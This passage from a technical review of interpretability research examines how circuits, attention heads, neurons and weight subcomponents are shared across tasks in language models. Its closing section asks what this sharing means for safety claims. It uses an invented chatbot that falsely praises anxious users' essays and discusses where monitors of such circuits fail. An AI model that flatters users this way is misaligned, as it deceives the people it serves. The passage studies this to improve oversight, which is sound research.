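Overlap between circuits means little when the parts are this large. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, each with 9,216 neurons, and the circuits EAP-IG found consisted almost entirely of these blocks. By the formula given earlier for neurons, two random selections of 23 of the 26 blocks would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.79. The actual overlaps in the Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, which is roughly what one would expect regardless of what the tasks had in common.

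Sharing a block also does not show multiplexing within its neurons, because two tasks could use separate neurons in it. This seems to be common, since the neuron circuits barely overlapped for most pairs of tasks, apart from the two sets of science questions.

A large circuit also makes the ablation hard to interpret. Setting most of a model's MLP blocks to zero puts it in a state that never occurs in normal use, which might make it fail at any task. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiments with mean ablation, using averages over the corrupted prompts for the task they were testing. The specificity gaps for heads and MLP blocks were still small, at 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP. For neurons, the gaps rose to 36.1 points for EAP-IG and 30.7 for RelP.

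This rules out the choice of zero as the main explanation, but not general damage, since a model whose MLP blocks mostly write constants has lost much of its ability to process a particular prompt. The random control also has a problem, because Gemma 2 2B's circuit for addition contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, which leaves too few for a control of the same make-up. The necessity scores for heads and MLP blocks are therefore less reliable than those for neurons.

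Ablating whole components can still be selective, as it was for addition. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one task, counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. For most tasks, ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most, and ablating the exclusive ones harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. But ablating the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent on the other tasks.

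One possible reason is that addition depends on more of the MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit included all 28, while the other tasks' circuits included roughly 16 to 21. Removing the extra blocks could then ruin addition and leave the other tasks mostly intact.

### What all six tasks share

The six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). If the same numbers of MLP blocks and heads had been chosen at random for each circuit, only about three MLP blocks and almost certainly no heads would have appeared in all six.

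Li and Subramani looked at where the three heads attend from the end of the prompt. Head L4H10 gives 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it is mostly idle at that point. Head L15H18 gives 74 per cent to the body of the prompt, where it attends especially to the digits in addition, the truth values in logic and the names in the name task. Head L9H21 splits its attention between the start marker and the prompt, where it tends to attend to the answer labels of multiple-choice questions.

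L15H18 may well have a general function, such as fetching whatever the question is about. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 16 prompts per task and covers only where the head attends, not what it writes. The 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared set, have not been examined.

Li and Subramani also suggest a more favourable reading of their result, that circuits may overlap because training produces general operations, such as retrieving and linking information, that a model can apply to many tasks, including new ones. The shared core would then be worth studying for its own sake, and the lack of specificity would be a property of the model rather than a fault in the search. This is plausible, but overlap cannot establish it. The 78 per cent overlap between the name and colour circuits of GPT-2 Medium was similarly ambiguous until the four-head repair tested what some of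 the shared heads do.

### Circuits made of features

Li and Subramani tested whether sparse autoencoder features are both consistent and specific, using about 426,000 features of the residual stream in Gemma-2-2B. They found that feature circuits behave much like neuron circuits, even though each feature is meant to stand for one property.

| Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Consistency | Specificity gap (% of normal accuracy) |
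|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7 |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3 |

Most of the gain in consistency over neurons came from addition, where consistency rose from 4 to 41 per cent. The clearest advantage of features was that their circuits were smaller, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. The autoencoders also missed between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance in the stream, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani left this part in place during the ablations, so it could have carried some of the computation.

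The name task shows how consistency can be low even if a model solves every example the same way. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing each example's own top features instead cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. We would expect this if the model applied one method to "Anna" in one prompt and to "Mary" in another, and a test that only counts recurring features would not detect that shared method.

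Other work supports the view that small units are specific to particular tasks, with exceptions. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing groups of features found for facts about countries had little effect on most other tasks. But removing those found for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on all the tasks tested, with the lowest scores between 62 and 73 per cent. Sun and colleagues located neurons for each of six instruction-following tasks and found that restoring a task's neurons usually helped that task the most.

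### Different circuits for the same task

A small overlap between two tasks' circuits does not show that the tasks use separate computations, because even a single task can have two circuits that barely overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits for the name task in GPT-2 that each answered every prompt correctly when run alone. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Both circuits therefore passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency.

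Chen and colleagues argue that several mechanisms for the task exist side by side in the intact model. Their experiment better supports a weaker claim, that the model's weights contain several sets of connections able to do the task. Their search penalised the second circuit for reusing connections from the first and ran each circuit with everything else set to zero. A circuit could succeed under those conditions without contributing much to the task in the intact model.

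A search can also return different circuits when the computation seems to be the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D" and later has to follow "A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were larger. But connections found for only one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by the circuits for most ranges recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

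The researchers call this "phantom specialization". They also trained small transformers to copy under one cue and to answer from memory under another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. Their tests found a difference in function between these rules, so the tests were able to detect such differences even though they found none between rare and common tokens. One likely cause of the phantom differences is redundancy, because a circuit search can keep either of two routes that do the same job. Redundancy also hid the borrow heads in the small arithmetic models.

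Their results also show that a circuit's apparent accuracy depends on the sufficiency test. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of the components they select, including connections that the search rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The circuit found for a task also depends on the prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits changed when researchers resampled the data and were less stable in larger models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends searching separately for each prompt template, because different templates activate different circuits.

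In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the name task one prompt at a time. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names. Across four languages, models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A circuit can therefore be much more consistent when described by its components than when described by the signals between them.

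### A common core of heads

Studies of attention heads avoid the problem of very large MLP blocks and find both general and task-specific heads. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small, measuring how much the directions associated with a group of heads raised the correct answer's logit relative to the alternative. A group of nine heads in the first three layers helped with every task, with increases from 0.86 to 4.51. A group of six later heads helped only with the name task, with an increase of 0.67.

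Another two heads raised the scores on two versions of a number-comparison task by 0.32 and 0.40, but lowered the score on the name task by 0.50. These two heads belong to number comparison if belonging to a task means helping only that task, but not if it means affecting only that task.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) examines attention heads that earlier research had described as largely specific to one relation. These heads contribute to contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to repeat tokens from its prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word, although the model can otherwise answer correctly.

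Zheng and Shi tested 19 relations, such as a country and its capital or an object and its material, from four families. For each relation, they searched the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 whose removal best restored the correct answer's lead over the distracting one. They also ran one search on a mixture of all the relations. A recovery score of 1 means that removing the heads restored all of the lead lost to the distraction, and a higher score means that the lead became larger than it was before the distraction.

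| Heads removed (80 in each case) | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on the mixture of all relations | 1.464 |
| Found on the relation being tested | 1.404 |
| Found on that relation's family | 1.306 |
| Found on the family, leaving out the mixture's heads | 0.959 |
| Rarely found by the single-relation searches | 0.082 |

The searches returned different sets of heads, but the sets shared a common core. On average, a single-relation set shared 33 heads with the mixture's set of 80, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of the mixture's 80 heads appeared in at least one single-relation search, but this is much weaker evidence because 19 random sets of 80 would be expected to include about 63 of them.

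The heads also kept much of their effect when Zheng and Shi tested them on another relation. Removing a relation's own heads raised the correct answer's lead by 4.72 on average. Removing heads found for another relation in the same family raised it by 3.16, and removing heads from a different family raised it by 2.80. A set found for one relation is therefore partly specific to it, but still has about 59 per cent of its effect on relations from other families. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

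General damage does not explain these results, since removing random heads did not help. In a gentler intervention, Zheng and Shi replaced the core heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the same prompt without the distraction. This recovered 60 per cent of the lost lead, compared with 6.5 per cent for the rarely found heads. The core heads therefore carry information about the distraction, though the experiment doesn't show whether they all handle it in the same way.

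The narrower searches had larger side effects. On ordinary prompts with no distraction, the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions 82.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 72.2 per cent when the heads found for capital cities were removed, but was 84.1 per cent when the mixture's heads were removed. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to complete that relation normally. The model also uses the common core for legitimate purposes. On tasks where it had to learn made-up pairings from the prompt, removing the core reduced how often the right answer was in the top ten from 66.9 to 61.0 per cent.

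## Do features or pieces of the weights separate the shared functions?

Features and pieces of weight matrices can separate many functions that share a head or a neuron, but these smaller units can also be reused. One feature can have different effects in different tasks, and one piece of a weight matrix can take part in several behaviours. Some methods also split a general function into many narrow parts, so finding many parts in a head does not show that the head does many different things.

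### Explaining attention with pairs of features

To explain why a head attended to a token, Kamath and colleagues split the attention score into one term for every pair of query and key features, as in the "Mary Sue" prompt, and look at the largest terms. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which miss part of the residual stream, so some terms contain that missing part instead of a feature.

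The terms add up to the exact score only if the error terms are included. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the query-key space into a few interpretable subspaces and measures how much of the score they leave unexplained. It tests this method on the filter heads, among other cases, and locates the subspaces that encode categories of items.

A second step shows what the attention was for. For a source feature $s$ and a feature $t$ that it influences in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

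$$z_s\, z_t\; A^h_{ts}\; f_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_s$$

Here $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the position of $t$ to the position of $s$, and the last part measures how strongly the head turns feature $s$ into feature $t$. If two heads attend equally to the source but one writes twice as strongly towards $t$, that head gets twice the credit.

Kamath and colleagues used these two steps to find heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that check whether a statement is right. One prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't. The "yellow" and "banana" features together raise the concordance heads' score and lower the discordance heads' score, while "red" and "banana" do the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in these heads'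 queries, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

The same heads distinguish "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". The important query features represent numbers that are five apart, and the key features represent 5 or 6. One rule, "check whether the query and key agree", could cover both the colours of things and the spacing of numbers, although counting feature pairs would give two separate functions.

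The heads' weights give some support to the single rule. The eigenvalues of the combined matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ are mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. Roughly, a property present at both positions raises the score when the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it when the eigenvalue is negative. This check does not depend on how the autoencoder divided the features. Kamath and colleagues still call their conclusion preliminary, and they describe an intervention only for the banana prompt.

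Feature pairs are therefore more useful for identifying the content a head matched than for counting its operations. They can also make a single head seem more decisive than it is. In a prompt about Aunt Sally, the researchers had to change the scores of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". They suspect that later heads compensated, because changing fewer than half as many was enough when they froze the attention of all the other heads.

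*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* takes the parts from the head's own weights instead of using an autoencoder. For each head of GPT-2 Small, it uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix that combines queries and keys into 64 perpendicular terms. For a given pair of tokens, it discards the largest set of terms whose values add up to zero or less and keeps the rest as the signal. If a head had only six terms, with values 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −1, the method would discard the last four, which add up to −0.2, and keep 6 and 4.

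In the name task, it usually kept 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. The terms it kept depended on the input, so different behaviours of one head could show up as different sets of terms. But a single term may serve several behaviours, because a head that detects more than 64 things has to use some of its 64 terms for more than one of them.

### Replacing the attention layer

Researchers can also train a substitute for a whole attention layer, built from parts that are each too simple to do several jobs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report several attempts made at Anthropic to do this. They liken the work to preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

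Their first substitute had many more heads than the original layer. They trained it to reproduce the original's output, with a penalty that favoured simple heads. Some of the new heads performed induction, and others each followed one fixed rule for predicting the next token from the current token and an earlier one. But the results were always somewhat messy. They mainly blame the training, which involved many design choices and no clear way to compare them.

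They next trained a "multitoken transcoder" with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. It kept the original attention patterns but let each feature combine the patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. This is good evidence that some functions are spread over several heads, so a single head can be too small a unit of analysis as well as too large.

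A single layer may also be too small a unit. An autoencoder trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error.

Jermyn and colleagues also grouped the features by the heads they used and found that the group sizes varied smoothly. If heads performed two distinct types of function, such as narrow rules that move one fact and broad copying that moves many, we would expect many small groups and a few large ones. There may be no natural boundary between a broad function and a collection of related narrow ones, which would help explain why surveys of heads give such different counts.

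The multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does. The researchers tried to rebuild the patterns from matched query and key features, each with a single direction. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features of other kinds hardly improved it. The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of single directions cannot reproduce how a head attends.

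He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made a replacement layer work by simplifying only what the heads write. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the 32 heads of each layer with about 32,000 small units, of which 128 are active at each token. Each unit writes along one direction, as a neuron does, so it cannot write two results separately. In Pythia-160M, one unit completes acronyms and another promotes the next number, while the successor head described earlier, from a different model, did both.

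The units also show how attention delivers the numbers in a sum. For "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B bring the first number to the last position:

| Unit | Numbers it responds to |
|---|---|
| First | 27 to 43 |
| Second | Those ending in 4, 5 or 6 |
| Third | Those ending in 6, 7 or 8 |

Only 36 meets all three conditions. Another three units together identify 62 in the same way. No single unit identifies either number, and at this stage the units carry only the inputs. A general function like this would be useful for any operation on 36 and 62.

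About a quarter of the units drew on several original heads. One unit that performs induction on the word "you" came almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M. In one test, a language model could describe the units about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties for the units.

The replacement is weaker evidence about where heads attend. He and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave the units smaller queries and keys, so they kept the original size and made groups of units share them. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group has 128 units. They acknowledge that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head, except that only a few of its units may be active at once. In some groups the units have nothing obvious in common, so the shared attention may still combine unrelated reasons to attend.

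The method also splits functions that are probably general. Separate units perform induction on "you", on surnames and on abbreviations, although all of them look for an earlier match and copy what followed. This makes the units useful for finding what a head can write, but their number is weak evidence of how many rules the head follows. Another drawback is that the replacement has eight times as many parameters per layer as the original.

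One could instead retrain the model so that its attention is easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. The retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original to account for 90 per cent of the attributed effect. But if the original model shares its heads in a different way, studying the retrained one will not reveal it.

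### One addition feature in several kinds of text

Features can also be shared between tasks, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers studied the model with transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a larger set of mostly inactive features. For "36+59=", some features compute the approximate size of the sum and others compute its last digit. One last-digit feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so that the sum ends in 5.

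The researchers then searched ordinary text for this feature and found it in places where nobody had asked for a sum.

| Text | What the model adds | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| "36+59=" | 36 and 59 | 95 |
| A table of astronomical measurements | A start at minute 6 and a duration of about 39 minutes | 45 |
| A reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The volume number and 1959, the year before the journal began | 1995 |

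The researchers tested the last case by replacing the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9. The model then predicted 1998 instead of 1995, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is strong evidence that the feature does the same calculation for a publication date as for an arithmetic problem, although the researchers do not explain what makes the model add.

The same feature can also have different effects in different tasks. When the model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9", as they would for a plain sum. They also activate later features that use the 9 as a step towards 27, and other features that recognise the type of expression help this second route determine the answer. The label "4 + 5" is accurate in both tasks, but we can't predict from it whether the model will say "9". An engineer who removed the 4 + 5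 features to prevent a wrong answer of "9" could also damage the calculation that leads to 27.

Transcoder features may not always be a finer unit than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many of them in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise". The paper tested how much of a model's computation passes through the chosen units rather than through unexplained error. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders did better than keeping only the strongest neurons, but another did not.

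### Splitting the weights

Transcoders and replacement layers are new networks trained to imitate the original one, and they may reach the right output in a different way than it does. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original weights into pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the company Goodfire, applies a version of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer.

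The method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a parameter subcomponent. It takes the dot product of its input with $v_c$ and scales $u_c by the result. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows them to represent functions in superposition.

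Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours sums in which few subcomponents are important at any one token. It also requires that removing the unimportant ones, fully or partly and in any combination, changes the model's predictions little.

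The words "in any combination" make this test much stricter than the usual ablation test. Suppose two subcomponents write 5 and −5 in the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed everything judged unimportant at once could miss them. Removing only one changes the result by 5, so the stricter test counts both as important.

The requirement also prevents the method from finding specialists that don't exist. Suppose the original weights write 2 for three kinds of input. A misleading sum could contain three subcomponents that each write 2 for all these inputs, plus a remainder of −4 to make the total correct. The method could then label a different subcomponent as the only important one for each kind of input. The output would be correct with only that subcomponent present, but it would be 6 with all three present and the remainder removed, so this sum would fail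 the requirement.

With thousands of subcomponents, nobody can test every combination. Training therefore removes random combinations and also uses an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the removals that would change the predictions most. The predictions should change little under both kinds of removal.

The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only about 10,000 overall and an average of 205 at each token. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they repeated the training with half to four times the capacity. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to capacity, because the transcoders kept splitting broad features into narrower ones. Parameter decomposition is therefore less likely than a transcoder to split one general function into dozens.

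The method's other advantages over transcoders are less certain. When each method had its usual training objective, the decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. This lead disappeared when both methods had the same objective, though the decomposition still performed better on an objective it had not been trained for.

### Attention pieces that cross heads

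Parameter subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer, so they can describe a function that several heads share. In the model's second attention layer, the decomposition found 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. Each head's attention score is a sum over the 720 possible query-key pairs, plus the small remainder. This sum has the same form as the sum over feature pairs, but it pairs subcomponents of the weights instead of features.

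One head in this layer, L1H1, gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Most of this behaviour comes from query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which are important at nearly every token. Both also have substantial weights in other heads. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

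The heads share this rule for where to attend, but they seem to carry different information. Their OV circuits read from parts of the residual stream that overlap no more than expected by chance, though the researchers describe this evidence as weak. If this interpretation is right, the layer has one general rule for attending to recent tokens and uses several heads to move more information than one head could carry.

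L1H1 also attends to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This behaviour comes from key subcomponent 119, which is important at 16 per cent of tokens. The decomposition therefore separates two behaviours of one head. But both use query subcomponent 316, so each behaviour corresponds to a pair of subcomponents. Calling 316 "the previous-token subcomponent" would repeat the mistake of naming a head after one task. The evidence for the second behaviour comes from the weights and attention scores, without a separate ablation.

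Whether a subcomponent matters can also depend on which others are active. Query subcomponent 308 is active on most forms of verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", because it can then match two key subcomponents that respond to those words. In "he is", it is active but usually makes no difference.

### Pieces with two jobs

A subcomponent may also combine unrelated functions, even though it has the simplest form a matrix can have. Suppose one function reads direction $v_1$ and another reads $v_2$, but both write along $u$. Adding them gives

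$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top$$

which is a single subcomponent again. If the two functions never occur at the same token, merging them does not increase the number of important subcomponents at any token. The method therefore has an extra penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, which encourages it to keep such functions apart.

The penalty does not always separate unrelated computations. The researchers saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two, one when the input pointed along $v_c$ and another when it pointed the opposite way. Gated neurons can have two uses for the same reason. Another subcomponent, in the first MLP layer, was active on female names and text about women, but also on scientific text.

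This subcomponent helps the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the subcomponents that mattered for this prediction, once without the adversary and once with it.

| | Without the adversary | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" using only these | 0.895 | 1.000 |
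| Probability of "her" when the adversary chooses what else to include | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Some of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female, and others detect a verb that a pronoun could follow. Together they are sufficient for the prediction in the usual sense, and they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But the adversary can make the prediction fail by restoring parts of the model that the search had rejected, so other subcomponents must normally suppress those parts. A circuit may therefore look small and specific because it leaves out the parts that suppress other answers.

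For "The prince lost", the stricter search kept 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appeared at the same positions in the princess prompt. The two predictions share most of their subcomponents, including those that respond to the verb, but the ones that carry femaleness appear only for the princess. With the six subcomponents that the looser search kept for the prince, the model predicted "his" even for the princess, which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns.

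### Editing one piece by hand

If a subcomponent had only one function, an engineer could change that function without affecting others. The Goodfire researchers tested this on emoticons such as ":)". They chose one of six subcomponents that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and changed the direction it writes so that it promoted the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, and its handling of colons in ordinary text was largely unaffected.

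To measure the side effects, they compared the edited and original models' predictions on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on other text. They also trained LoRA adapters, which are small weight updates, to make the same change while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons than the hand edit, but more elsewhere. One trained on 947 examples did better in both places.

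The comparison slightly understates the case for the hand edit, because the researchers used the chosen subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples. Without the decomposition, they would have needed another way to label those examples. However, they deliberately picked a task that had its own subcomponents. The edit shows that some functions are separate enough to change by hand, but it does not test a function that shares its subcomponents with another task.

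The decomposition as a whole is also less faithful than the method aims for. An adversary changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 search steps, 25.3 with 160, and 40.2 with 320. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore wrecks the model's output. Some of these failures may be harmless, since an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of noise that would almost never add up by chance. The researchers do not know how much resistance to an adversary is enough.

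Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important also raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model reached after 12 per cent of its training. The subcomponents that were kept could therefore be missing a rare function. The decomposition does not yet show how subcomponents combine inside the non-linear parts of the network, and nobody has published results from this version of the method on a model close to the size of current ones.

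### Recovering circuits that share weights

Nobody knows the correct list of functions in a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a decomposition has found them. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, built toy models in which the functions are known. Their toy model of circuit superposition has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 10 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with random weights between 0 and 3, and few inputs are active at a time.

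The natural circuits are the 10 inputs' separate contributions to the outputs. These circuits must share the five hidden units, and the connections from those units to any one output serve all 10 inputs, so sorting the hidden units or individual connections into 10 groups could not separate the circuits. Each circuit is a direction in the space of all the weights, and these directions overlap.

Chrisman and colleagues took pairs of inputs and calculated how a small change to each weight would move the output for one input towards or away from the output for the other. They then looked for a set of directions in weight space such that just a few could reproduce the pattern of changes for any pair. They found 10 directions, each corresponding mainly to one input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4 per cent. The weights they worked out from these directions closely matched the ones used to build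 the task ($r^2$ = 0.92).

This success depended on conditions that may not hold in a language model. Only a few circuits were active for each input. If all of them were always active together, the changes would do little to distinguish one circuit from another. The researchers also knew how many circuits to look for. In a second toy model with six larger circuits, the search often got stuck unless they allowed extra directions, some of which stayed unused.

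The method also assumes that small changes to the weights predict the effect of large ones. This assumption held fairly well in a toy model that squared each of five inputs. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, although large moves began to affect others. The reconstruction error was 32 per cent, which the researchers attribute largely to a setting that allowed too few directions per input.

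In one attention block of a language model trained on children's stories, 100 directions left an error of 40 per cent. Many of them seemed to have a clear role, such as completing "Once upon" or predicting a character's name after "and". But the researchers had no known circuits to compare them with, so a clear role is not evidence that the model's computation is divided in the same way.

The small models that add and subtract would be a useful intermediate test, because researchers already know their subtasks. If parameter decomposition found separate subcomponents for the sum digit and the two difference digits, removing one should reduce accuracy only on the matching class of question. If it found only subcomponents that fetch the two input digits, that would support the view that the heads have a general function and later layers do the calculation.

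## What does shared use mean for safety claims?

Shared use rarely refutes the claim that a circuit produces a behaviour, but it often refutes the claim that editing the circuit will change nothing else. Claims about monitoring fall in between, because a monitor can sometimes tell a component's different uses apart. Experiments on refusal and sycophancy have found substantial sharing. The strongest evidence for isolated safety circuits shows that removing a small part of a model can disable a behaviour with limited harm to the model's other abilities, but it does not show that this part is separate from the rest of the model.

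### Four claims about a circuit

Suppose a chatbot praises weak essays when their authors seem anxious. In this invented example, a researcher finds a head that writes "the user is anxious" and shows that the feedback becomes honest without it. The researcher might then make four claims:

- This circuit produces the false praise.
- When the circuit is inactive, there is no false praise.
- Editing the circuit changes only the false praise.
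- Watching the circuit detects the false praise.

Suppose the same head also helps the model speak gently to bereaved users. It writes the same output in both conversations, but later layers turn that output into false praise in one and a gentle tone in the other, so this is a changed effect. The claim about production then holds only if the circuit includes those later layers. The claim about editing is false because editing the head would also make the model blunt with bereaved users. The claim about monitoring is false because the head is equally active in both conversations. The claim about inactivity holds if the head writes nothing at all, but it can fail if "inactive" means "below some threshold", because a signal too weak to matter in one context may strongly affect later layers in another.

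A switched function and parallel outputs threaten the claims in different ways:

| Claim | Switched function | Parallel outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit produces the behaviour | Holds where tested, but may fail in other contexts | Holds |
| It is inactive, so the behaviour is absent | Fails if the test for activity covers only one of the operations | Holds, but the component is rarely inactive |
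| Editing it changes only that behaviour | Fails unless the edit applies only in the right context | Fails if the edit removes the component, but can hold if it changes one direction |
| Watching it detects the behaviour | Holds if the monitor can tell the operations apart | Fails if the component writes the result even when the model does not use it |

Even without sharing, the claim about inactivity can be wrong, because a backup component may produce the behaviour instead.

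A component's general function undermines claims about editing and monitoring it, because the component does the same thing in harmless tasks. But generality can strengthen the claim that a component produces a behaviour. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports a small set of neurons that regulates safety behaviour across languages, so the claim "these neurons produce refusals" covers more cases.

### The same neurons for safety and helpfulness

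Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that many of the neurons that matter for safety also matter for helpfulness. They trained versions of three open models to be harmless and other versions to be helpful. The training could only rescale MLP neurons' activations, so each neuron kept its original weights. They then ranked the neurons by how much the training changed their activations.

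The rankings for safety and helpfulness were similar to each other and much less similar to those for reasoning or information extraction. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness. If each list contained 20,000 neurons, as in the main experiments, two random lists would share only about 600 to 1,100, depending on the model.

To test what the shared neurons do, Chen and colleagues ran the helpful version on a prompt and recorded these neurons' activations. They then ran the harmless version on the same prompt, replacing its activations for these neurons with the recorded ones. They added the token it predicted to the text and repeated both runs until the answer was complete. They also repeated the experiment with the two versions' roles swapped. One model scored each answer for harmfulness, and another scored it for helpfulness.

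| Model | Activations taken from | Placed in | Change in cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | Helpful version | Harmless version | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama2-7b | Harmless version | Helpful version | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7b | Helpful version | Harmless version | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7b | Harmless version | Helpful version | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7b | Helpful version | Harmless version | +2.8 | +2.1 |
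| Gemma-7b | Harmless version | Helpful version | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all three models, the helpful activations made the harmless version more helpful and less safe, and the harmless activations made the helpful version safer and less helpful. These neurons therefore help to produce safe behaviour, but adjusting them also changes helpfulness.

The kind of sharing is less clear. The two sets of activations come from differently trained versions of the model, so the experiment does not show that a single model switches the neurons between functions from one prompt to the next. Training that can only rescale neurons also has few ways to change a model, which may push both objectives towards the same neurons. Some of the top "safety neurons" in Llama2-7b promote food-related words, conjunctions or closing brackets, so the name gives little information about what these neurons output.

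The neurons still had some use for monitoring despite being shared. A classifier that read 1,500 of them at the end of the prompt averaged 79.4 per cent accuracy in predicting whether the answer would be harmful, on datasets it had not trained on. But those datasets consist of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, so they do not test how often the classifier would raise a false alarm when the neurons are active for other subtasks. Even at the same accuracy, if one request in 1,000 led to a harmful answer, the classifier would raise about 206 false alarms per 1,000 requests.

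### Three modes of sycophancy

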